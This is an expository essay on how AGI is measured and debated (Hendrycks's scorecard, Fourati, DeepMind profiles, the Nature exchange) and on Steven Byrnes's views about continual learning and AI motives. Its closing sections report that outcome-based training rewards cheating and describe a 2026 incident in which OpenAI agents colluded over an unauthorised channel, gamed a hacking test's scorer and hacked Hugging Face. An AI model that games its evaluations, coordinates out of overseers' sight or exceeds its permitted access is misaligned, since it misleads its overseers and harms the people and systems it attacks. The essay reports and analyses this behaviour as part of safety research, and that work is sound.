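| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
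| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning and mathematics account for 13 of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, and sight and hearing account for another 10. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

### What better reasoning would add

GPT-5 lost three points on reasoning. It got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, but only two of the four points for induction (finding a rule from examples). It also failed the one-point test of adaptation. In that test, you sort cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which one counts. You hear only "right" or "wrong" after each card, and the rule sometimes changes without warning.

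If GPT-5 earned those three points, its reasoning score would rise from 7 to the maximum of 10, and its total from 57 to 60. Its mathematics score is already at the maximum, so even with perfect marks in both areas it would be 40 points short of 100.

A more generous count includes points that better reasoning might earn in other abilities. GPT-5 got none of the two points for visual reasoning, such as rotating a shape in the mind, and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. A model might invent fewer facts if it checked its answers. Those six points would bring the total to 66. The remaining 34 are for abilities such as reacting quickly, telling which of two notes is higher and remembering what happened last week. Longer reasoning could even lower the score, since GPT-5 is slow when it thinks before answering.

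These scores are for a 2025 model. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026. A newer model would probably earn some of the missing reasoning points, because the best models of 2026 do very well at the ARC puzzles and the ARC games. The induction tasks resemble the puzzles, and the card test is somewhat like the games.

The scorecard counts theory of mind as a kind of reasoning, although people seem to use separate brain networks for the two. A rise in the reasoning score could therefore come from better performance on logic puzzles alone, which readers could see only in the subscores.

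The questions about other minds are also easy. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier, and the model has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for theory of mind here, but lost about a third of the points on the altered Sally and Anne stories that de Haan and colleagues gave it. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, yet GPT-5 sometimes told people to walk to the car wash. A model with full marks on the scorecard has the ability in ordinary cases, but may still fail in many unusual ones.

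Physical skill, such as a robot's ability to unscrew a bottle cap, doesn't count towards the score, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. The closest test item is a picture question about which way to move a zip to close a suitcase.

### Averages and weak points

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score. A system could score 90 and still have no lasting memory, which they liken to amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power.

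They also describe how developers work around models' weaknesses. An engineer may paste all of her company's code into a model at the start of every session, because it retains nothing from the day before. The model then seems to have a memory, but this method is expensive and fails on jobs that accumulate days or weeks of information.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to taking an average at all, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another. For example, a system that scores 50 and 50 on two abilities has the same average as one that scores 90 and 10.

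- The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is 50 for both.
- The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root. The even system gets √(50 × 50) = 50, but the uneven one gets √(90 × 10) = 30.
- The harmonic mean is harsher still. It leaves the even system at 50 and gives the uneven one 18.

The geometric mean of the ten ability scores is the tenth root of their product, so it is zero if any score is zero.

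Fourati uses a formula that covers all three:

overall score = (average of score^p)^(1/p)

This is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more a weak ability reduces the result. Fourati averages the results for p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 percent and GPT-5 24 percent.

Better reasoning counts for much less on this view. Raising GPT-5's reasoning score alone from 70 percent of the maximum to 100 would add three points to the ordinary average, as would raising its memory storage score alone from 0 to 30 percent. But the geometric mean would rise from about 15 percent to 16 with the better reasoning, and to 54 with the better memory.

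These figures depend heavily on how Fourati handles GPT-5's zero for memory storage. That zero would make the geometric mean zero as well, so Fourati replaces it with one millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1 percent, which seems no less reasonable for such rough scores, would give a geometric mean of about 39 percent and raise the final score from 24 to about 36.

Fourati finds some support in the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent, much closer to 24 than to the ordinary average. That match now looks like a coincidence, because the best models have since solved nearly all of those puzzles, and a score that high on Fourati's measure would require a system with hardly any weak abilities.

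The measure also gives strange results for some people. Suppose a deaf woman got zero for auditory processing and, for simplicity, full marks for the other nine abilities. Her ordinary average would be 90, but her geometric mean, even with Fourati's replacement for the zero, would be 25. Nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. She can read what others hear, whereas a person or a model that stores no new memories has no such easy substitute. How much a gap matters depends on which ability is missing and what can replace it, and the formula can't reflect this because it treats all ten abilities alike.

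### Profiles instead of totals

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, avoid the problem by not calculating a total. They did the work at Google DeepMind, and their list also has ten items. Eight are basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
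- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the eight. Social cognition would depend on perception and memory as well as reasoning, so a better reasoner with a poor memory for people might not get much better at dealing with them. Common sense falls mostly under memory, because it is knowledge of how the world works. Physical skill falls under generation, which includes controlling a body.

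Burnell and colleagues propose to fill in the scorecard like this:

1. The system takes a variety of tests for each faculty, with questions that its developers have not seen.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, the researchers work out what percentage of these people the system beats.

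A system might beat 98 percent of people at reasoning, 60 percent at memory and 20 percent at social cognition. If more training in mathematics then raised only its reasoning score, it would be clear that the gain had not carried over to memory or social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. Most people would also fall below the median on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. The actual share would be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but it would surely still be a minority. A low score on one faculty therefore isn't enough to show that a system lacks general intelligence.

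The framework measures what a system can do and deliberately ignores how, so it tests for human-level rather than human-like intelligence. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The person misses the 20 hardest, and the model misses 20 that a child could answer. They get the same score and rank the same against the human sample. The profile also doesn't show how much practice each needed. Burnell and colleagues want researchers to study how systems typically solve problems and what they tend to do, but as a separate question.

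They also want to test the whole system, including its tools. They admit that this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when you hand her a calculator. A system that looks up historical dates on the internet, for instance, does not show that it remembers any history. Under this framework, GPT-6 Astra would count as two systems with two profiles, because its score on the ARC games depended so much on its harness.

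The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems because good tests were missing for much of the list. In *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026), Burnell and Kelly announced a competition to create such tests, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June 2026. It covered the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Reasoning was not among them, so the ability researchers can measure best is one that has been improving quickly, which could easily make progress look more general than it is.

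### The case that it has arrived

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by a philosopher, Eddy Keming Chen, and three colleagues from computer science, linguistics and philosophy. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer that it does. Their argument, judging by the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* and other accounts, goes roughly as follows:

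1. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, although there is no exact line between having it and lacking it.
2. General intelligence means being able to do many kinds of mental task (breadth) and to do them well (depth).
3. We credit other people with it because of what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads first.
4. We should not demand more of a machine than we demand of a person.
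5. Language models now do as much as we demand of people, and often more.

In their comment, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California. The lowest, the Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation, and in a 2025 study people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several subjects, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that models have reached the first two tiers and that hardly any person reaches the third.

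They then reject several requirements that critics set. General intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, since people have false memories and biases. It doesn't have to cover everything, since no individual can do every mental task, and it doesn't have to work like a human brain. A model that acts only when somebody asks it to can still be intelligent, as an oracle would be. General intelligence doesn't require a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and we would think an alien intelligent even if it communicated with us only by radio.

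The comment says that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. They are equally good at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently someone learns, so by his definition the faster learner is more intelligent. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Will Conner objects that Hawking did have a body, and that people who think bodies matter usually have in mind the feedback an agent gets from its surroundings.

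Much of the expert-tier evidence, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, concerns abilities that reasoning training improves. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics on the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues but scored only 57 overall. Chen and colleagues could accept every number in that table, though, because they ask whether a model has enough abilities to count as generally intelligent, not whether it matches an educated adult in all ten. David Duffy, another contributor to Daily Nous, likens a model's forgetfulness to Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doubts that a person with such a deficit would lack general intelligence.

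### Same answers, different processes

Some critics accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition as they go. Daniel Story, a philosopher writing on Daily Nous, notes that they start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Yet when they discuss bodies, they call it a human-centred bias to expect control of movement. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same, and objects more to the question than to the answer.

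In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in Nature, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also object to the definition. They say that researchers originally used "AGI" for systems that cope flexibly with new situations, and that success on tests developers can train for is poor evidence of such flexibility. In their view, models still lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up problems and correct the results.

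They argue more generally that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. It doesn't follow that pigeons have our concept of a person. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a similar case in which language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident answer anyway.

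This is good evidence that the models were not judging the way humans do. It is weaker evidence that behaviour can't settle the matter, because the researchers found the difference by looking at more behaviour. They would have missed it if they had recorded only the final verdicts. Likewise, if a pigeon lacks the concept of a person, further experiments should reveal that.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a purer version of the argument on Daily Nous. He imagines an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up its replies would pass any written test, yet it would have no intelligence. Nobody could build such a table, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different strings of 20 words, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin accepts this and says it makes no difference, because the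 example shows that giving good answers is different from being intelligent.

He is right about that, but the example doesn't show that language models resemble the table. A model that plays a game it has never seen can't be looking up the moves, so it must be working them out somehow. Maudlin's other point is more useful. You can normally recognise an apple at a glance, but you would be wise to look more closely if you knew somebody was making convincing fakes. Developers train language models to write as people do, so it is reasonable, not prejudiced, to ask for more evidence from a model than from a person who writes the same sentences.

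Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, raises the same suspicion. He argues that it is circular to build a system to produce the signs of intelligence and then treat those signs as proof. He would rather say that a model behaves as if it knows the law than that it knows the law. This objection works well against the Turing test, where the task is to sound human, but less well against a program that runs or a proof that holds, since neither depends on giving the right impression. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes.

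In another Nature reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) rejects the comparison with people altogether. Vannacci argues that we explain what people do by their intelligence because we have no full account of how human minds work. We can already explain what language models do, because engineers built them to predict the next token. Vannacci would accept that a machine had general intelligence only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

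That standard seems impossible for any machine to meet, since everything a machine does has some mechanism behind it. It also seems to imply that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how brains produce speech and plans. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't tell us how it solved a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

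### Uneven abilities

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how people and machines form concepts, raises a different worry about test scores in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. In people, one skill predicts similar skills. Somebody who can do advanced mathematics can do a primary-school sum, and somebody who understands a question will usually understand it when it is reworded. Language models are much less predictable. Researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for this mixture of excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on similar ones.

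Her example comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, whatever their size. A model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when problems included details like this, though today's best models may well not.

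Mitchell adds that tests designed for people make assumptions that may not hold for machines. A bar exam with a few hundred questions can help us judge a future lawyer, partly because no candidate has memorised a large part of the internet. Machines can also score well for the wrong reasons. One neural network learned to recognise skin cancer partly by detecting a ruler in the photograph, because doctors had often measured the dangerous spots.

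The problem affects both scorecards, but especially the one by Hendrycks and colleagues. Psychologists grouped their tests into ten broad abilities because people's results on them correlate, so we can learn about a person from a short test of theory of mind. We learn much less from the same test if a model can answer the question about the Pringles can but then fail to notice that a flower is in plain view. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions and trying similar ones, but this helps only if testers think of the variations that the model fails on.

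However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many abilities of AI systems improved together as the amount of computation used in training increased. A model that is better overall does tend to be better at most tasks. This lets us predict which of two models will score higher, but not which questions either will get wrong.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) proposes that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, rather than a single capacity. Both sides of the dispute could use this conclusion. On this view, a system could have a great deal of general intelligence while making errors that few people would make, and no single scale would rank it above or below a person.

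### A dispute about facts or about a word

Imagining evidence that would satisfy a critic is one way to find out what the two sides disagree about. For example, a model might get full marks on both scorecards, cope with any rewording, and do ordinary jobs for years with no more help than a human colleague needs.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues would have to withdraw most of their objections, which concern unreliability, trouble with new situations and dependence on people. They would still ask whether the model judged evidence as people do, but much of their disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about how well models work outside tests. Later evidence on that is mixed. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than most people need, which counts against the claim that models cannot handle anything new. But even the best model in Wu and colleagues' test went along with nearly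 half of the impossible requests.

The imaginary model would not satisfy Vannacci, because its mechanism would still explain what it did. Maudlin would first want to know how it worked. They disagree with Chen and colleagues about what the word "intelligence" means and what counts as evidence for it, so higher scores alone can't resolve the disagreement. They can't settle the argument over bodies either. Everyone agrees that Hawking could hardly move and that language models can't tie a shoelace by themselves, but they dispute whether these facts have anything to do with intelligence.

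The two sides are much closer on whether language models are human-like. Mitchell says that whatever models of the world these systems have "are not like ours". Chen and colleagues call the machines both more alien and more human than anyone imagined, and their case depends on the premise that intelligence need not follow the human pattern. Even if they are right that general intelligence has arrived, a model that reasons brilliantly but forgets every conversation and has never handled a physical object would still not have human-like intelligence.

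## Learning and motives: Steven Byrnes's argument about brains and language models

On the scorecard by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got no points for storing new memories. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks this weakness comes from the way language models learn, and that more reasoning will not remove it. He also thinks the way a system learns affects whether it will be kind.

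### The argument in steps

Byrnes set out his view in June 2025 in two blog posts, *Foom & Doom 1* and *Foom & Doom 2*. "Foom" is slang for an AI system going from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in a very short time, and "doom" is what he expects to follow. The forecast rests on an argument about learning, which he extended in March 2026 in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*:

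1. General intelligence is the ability to work out how to do things you don't yet know how to do. People invented farming, science and rockets with nobody to teach them.
2. The brain does this with a fairly simple learning method. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in our genome, which is small, and the cortex, the brain's outer layer, largely repeats one pattern about 100 million times.
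3. Engineers could discover this method and build it into a machine, which Byrnes calls "brain-like AGI". It would not have to copy individual neurons or have human wishes. It would start out knowing almost nothing, act, and keep changing its own parameters in response to rewards.
4. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating what people have written. This gives them existing knowledge quickly but does little to take them beyond it.
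5. To go beyond existing knowledge, a learner has to build new ideas on earlier new ideas, often for years. People can do this because learning changes their brains permanently.
6. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it reasons. A longer chain of thought gives it more text to work from, but it reads that text with the same understanding as before.
7. Language models will therefore never do everything that people can, and a different kind of system will.

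In the 2025 posts, Byrnes presents the last step of his argument as a belief that could be wrong, without defending it, and expects us to find out quite soon. In the 2026 post he tells readers not to conclude from his argument that language models can't reach superintelligence. LeCun also wants a different kind of system, but mainly so that it can predict the physical world.

The second step is weaker than it looks. The brain is proof that some learning method leads to general intelligence, but other methods may lead there too. Byrnes himself says that nobody knows how the cortex works and that the dozens of theories about it contradict one another, so it is hard to be confident that the brain's method is simple.

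### Copying without wanting to

Learning to predict text makes a language model tend to write the words it has read. Byrnes points out that people, by contrast, imitate others when they want to. If someone you admire takes up skateboarding, you may try it too, but you probably won't if it's someone you despise.

He illustrates how much a model owes to imitation with invented numbers for a difficult mathematical proof:

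| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10^50 |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on people's preferences | 1% |
| After training on checkable answers | 30% |

Learning to predict text, the imitation stage, multiplies the chance by 10^47. The two later stages together multiply it by 300, or about 10^2.5. Imitation therefore accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten, or 95 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

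This way of counting favours imitation, because most of those powers of ten come from writing readable English instead of random characters. For somebody who needs the proof, the rise from 0.1 to 30 percent matters more. Byrnes supports his view with Yue and colleagues' finding that training on checkable answers mostly adds reliability, though he isn't sure how far to trust their numbers.

Byrnes's most striking example of learning without imitation is language. Children who grow up with no grammatical language around them will create one together, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language, but a language model trained on text without grammar would not begin to write grammatically. The example shows that children do more than imitate, but many linguists would say that children's brains had already evolved for grammar. If so, the example is weaker evidence for a general method of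 learning.

### A year in a new job

Continual learning means lasting change from experience after training. Suppose a woman starts work at an insurance company. In her first week she writes down which form to use for flood damage and which manager has to sign it. A year later she hardly looks at her notes. She can tell from the wording of a claim that something is missing, and can handle cases her notes don't cover.

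A language model in the same job could read the notes into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, at the start of each session. It would then know who signs the form, but it would read them as a newcomer every morning. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this with amnesia, in particular the kind that leaves old memories intact but prevents new ones from forming.

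Byrnes doubts that better notes would solve the problem. He argues that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert, and that no context would turn GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, into GPT-5.

Developers could instead train the model further on each day's work. But a neural network that learns something new tends to lose some of what it knew, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to reduce this problem by dividing learning between two regions. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. Today's language models have no equivalent of the hippocampus.

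### A textbook on an unknown subject

Byrnes argues that longer reasoning would not make up for a language model's fixed parameters, because the model could not teach itself a subject by writing about it. In his thought experiment, developers train a model on text with no trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. They then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, however long it reasoned.

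His reason is that a model produces each token by processing the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which can use only the results of earlier ones. You have to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. If too many new ideas build on each other in this way, the model runs out of layers and has to produce a token without having understood them. It starts the next token from the first layer with the same parameters, so the textbook is as hard to understand as before, and so are any notes the model has written. A student with the same books might need months, but each chapter would help her understand the next.

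A commenter on the post replied that a model can get around the limit by writing. It can write down what its last layers have worked out, and its first layers can then use those words. For example, it might write itself a simple explanation of a matrix and build on that. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that are especially useful to it. Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, so another would not help. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought larger ones might manage it.

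The critic is right that nothing rules it out in principle. Byrnes accepts that a model with enough room to write could carry out any computation, and only denies that it would understand the subject this way. Nobody has run the experiment, but the ARC games are a much easier version of it. GPT-6 Astra learned each game with its parameters fixed, often in fewer moves than people needed, so a model can learn something new from its context. But the games build on familiar ideas such as objects and walls, so they don't show that a model could learn a new branch of mathematics, which builds on new ideas.

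### Longer contexts and better notes

Most jobs don't require anyone to invent linear algebra, and in those jobs a long enough context might substitute for experience. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates how much computer work would fit in a model's context if it were recorded in screenshots. A million tokens hold up to half an hour, ten million about six hours, and ten billion eight months. The eight months must include nights and weekends, since at six hours per ten million tokens, ten billion hold 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. If text and sound are enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience.

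A model also has to use the record well. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes leaving an irrelevant note about an apple in two models' memories. Claude ignored the note, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentioned it. Newer models handle such notes better, and the article predicts that this kind of memory will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027.

Other researchers are trying to move experience from the context into the parameters. In February 2026, Sakana AI presented a system in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to the language model's parameters. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) proposes changing the context quickly and the parameters slowly. Changing only the context usually improves a model less than training does, but training alone risks catastrophic forgetting.

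Byrnes does not count Sakana's system as "real" continual learning, by which he means acquiring new ways of thinking as well as new facts. But his argument doesn't rule out a system that keeps retraining itself. If such a system worked, he says, the learning would come from the program that changes the parameters. Better reasoning would therefore not be the source of that learning, though it might help the system decide what to learn.

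The best practical evidence against Byrnes is that models already complete long tasks. Another commenter pointed out that ten years ago the same argument might have ruled out a model doing eight hours of expert programming, which involves learning one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person has to learn during such a task, but that someone who had read code day and night for a hundred years would not. His reply is plausible, but it makes his view harder to test, because he can attribute almost any success to what the model already knew.

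A fairer test would be a long project in a field that did not exist when developers trained the model. In March 2026, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new concepts. OpenAI has since credited GPT-5.6 Sol with solving open problems in mathematics, but solving a problem doesn't always require a new concept.

For many jobs, then, a model with good notes may perform at a human level, especially since it starts out with far more knowledge than any new employee. But it would not be human-like, because it would have to keep rereading its notes for even basic facts about its job, which a healthy person remembers.

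### Overseeing a system that keeps learning

Lasting learning would make AI systems more useful but also complicate alignment, which means getting them to pursue what people intend. Developers can now test a model and then release it with the same parameters. If the model kept learning after release, the test results would apply to an earlier version. It might learn of options it had never considered, and its aims could change as a result.

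Byrnes expects supervision to become harder too. Suppose an AI system has spent six months planning a new company, and its decisions depend on what it has learned about the market and the staff. A weaker but more trustworthy AI system could not just check one decision in a thousand, because it would have to learn much of the same material to judge even that one. If written notes turn out to be enough, supervisors will have an easier job, since they can at least read them.

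### What reasoning about people leaves out

Byrnes describes a man called Ahmed waiting in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social feelings can work out that Ahmed wants ice cream and that people who queue get some. If she wants ice cream too, she has learned how to get it, but nothing she has learned gives her a reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Hunters also work out what an animal wants in order to kill it. A model could therefore answer every question about Sally and Anne correctly without caring what happened to either of them.

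Byrnes thinks that people care about things largely because of parts of the brain that do little reasoning. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex and starts out with no knowledge, and a "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and follows rules set by our genes. The Steering Subsystem supplies the rewards. It makes pain bad and food good when you are hungry, as he explains in *Social drives 1*. He believes that some of these innate rewards are social, and that they give rise to compassion, friendship and respect for norms, but also to spite. Copying human drives into a machine would therefore not automatically make it kind.

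Byrnes's main evidence is that some psychopaths understand other people well but are indifferent to their suffering. He says that when psychologists tried to teach psychopaths empathy, the psychopaths learned to fake it better.

It is less clear how the social drives work. Byrnes calls his account a sketch, and one puzzle is how a system with fixed rules could respond to a thought the brain has to learn, such as "my friend is sad." Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses the division of the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers, but its endorsement is not new evidence.

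A rival explanation of kindness is habit. An agent that finds cooperation worthwhile 95 percent of the time might also cooperate the other 5 percent. Byrnes thinks people do this only because they already want to fit in. A selfish agent that could tell the two kinds of situation apart would cheat whenever cheating served it better. Upbringing also matters, since people with similar instincts grow up with different manners and morals. But none of these explanations attributes kindness to skill at reasoning.

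### Manners learned from text

A language model has no hypothalamus, yet it is usually polite and often considerate, which Byrnes attributes to imitation. People who behave kindly in the training text are seldom preparing to betray someone, so a model that continues the text as people would tends to stay kind. He therefore agrees with most AI safety researchers that 2025 models were generally not hiding ruthless plans.

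He worries about what later training does to this inheritance:

- After learning to predict text, a model's behaviour is mostly decent, with some that is rude or incoherent. A small part is kind only until betrayal would pay.
- Developers then reward answers that people like. This removes most of the rude and incoherent behaviour. But sincere kindness and false kindness look the same to whoever gives the reward, so the training cannot remove one and keep the other.
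- Training on checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, rewards success however the model achieves it. If cheating works, the model learns to cheat more often.

Byrnes's evidence for the last claim is thin. He cites heavy users' reports that reasoning models lied and cheated more than earlier ones, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted using flawed training tasks that let a model succeed by cheating. User reports cannot separate the effect of this training from the effects of other changes between models.

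A similar effect has been measured in DeepSeek's models. R1-Zero became worse at following instructions, while the finished R1, which had broader training, followed them well. Following instructions is not the same as kindness, but the case suggests that training for outcomes can weaken a useful behavior and that developers can repair at least some of the damage. Byrnes leaves open whether careful training could avoid the damage entirely.

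Byrnes's own estimates are also a reason to worry less for now. If nearly all of a model's behaviour comes from imitation, training for outcomes can't yet have removed much of what it learned from people. The danger should grow as developers do more of this training. It would be greatest in brain-like AGI, which would not begin by imitating people. Such an AGI would be kind only if its designers found a way to reward kindness itself, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write that reward.

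Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects a less abrupt change. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he said that developers would probably use language models as components of any such system, and that many of today's safety methods would carry over. If so, the new system might keep some habits that language models learned from people.

### Harm without human motives

An AI system can do damage without resembling a person. It needs a goal, enough skill and access to something important. The goal can be as narrow as getting a high score on a test.

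In July 2026, OpenAI agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps, hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by Greenblatt and two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on a test of their hacking skills, and they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheats. The agents had no bodies, and nothing in the summary suggests greed, anger or a wish for revenge. The cause is not yet clear. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators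 of such incidents to find out whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning encouraged the behaviour. Whatever the cause, the harm was real and did not depend on whether the agents were like people.
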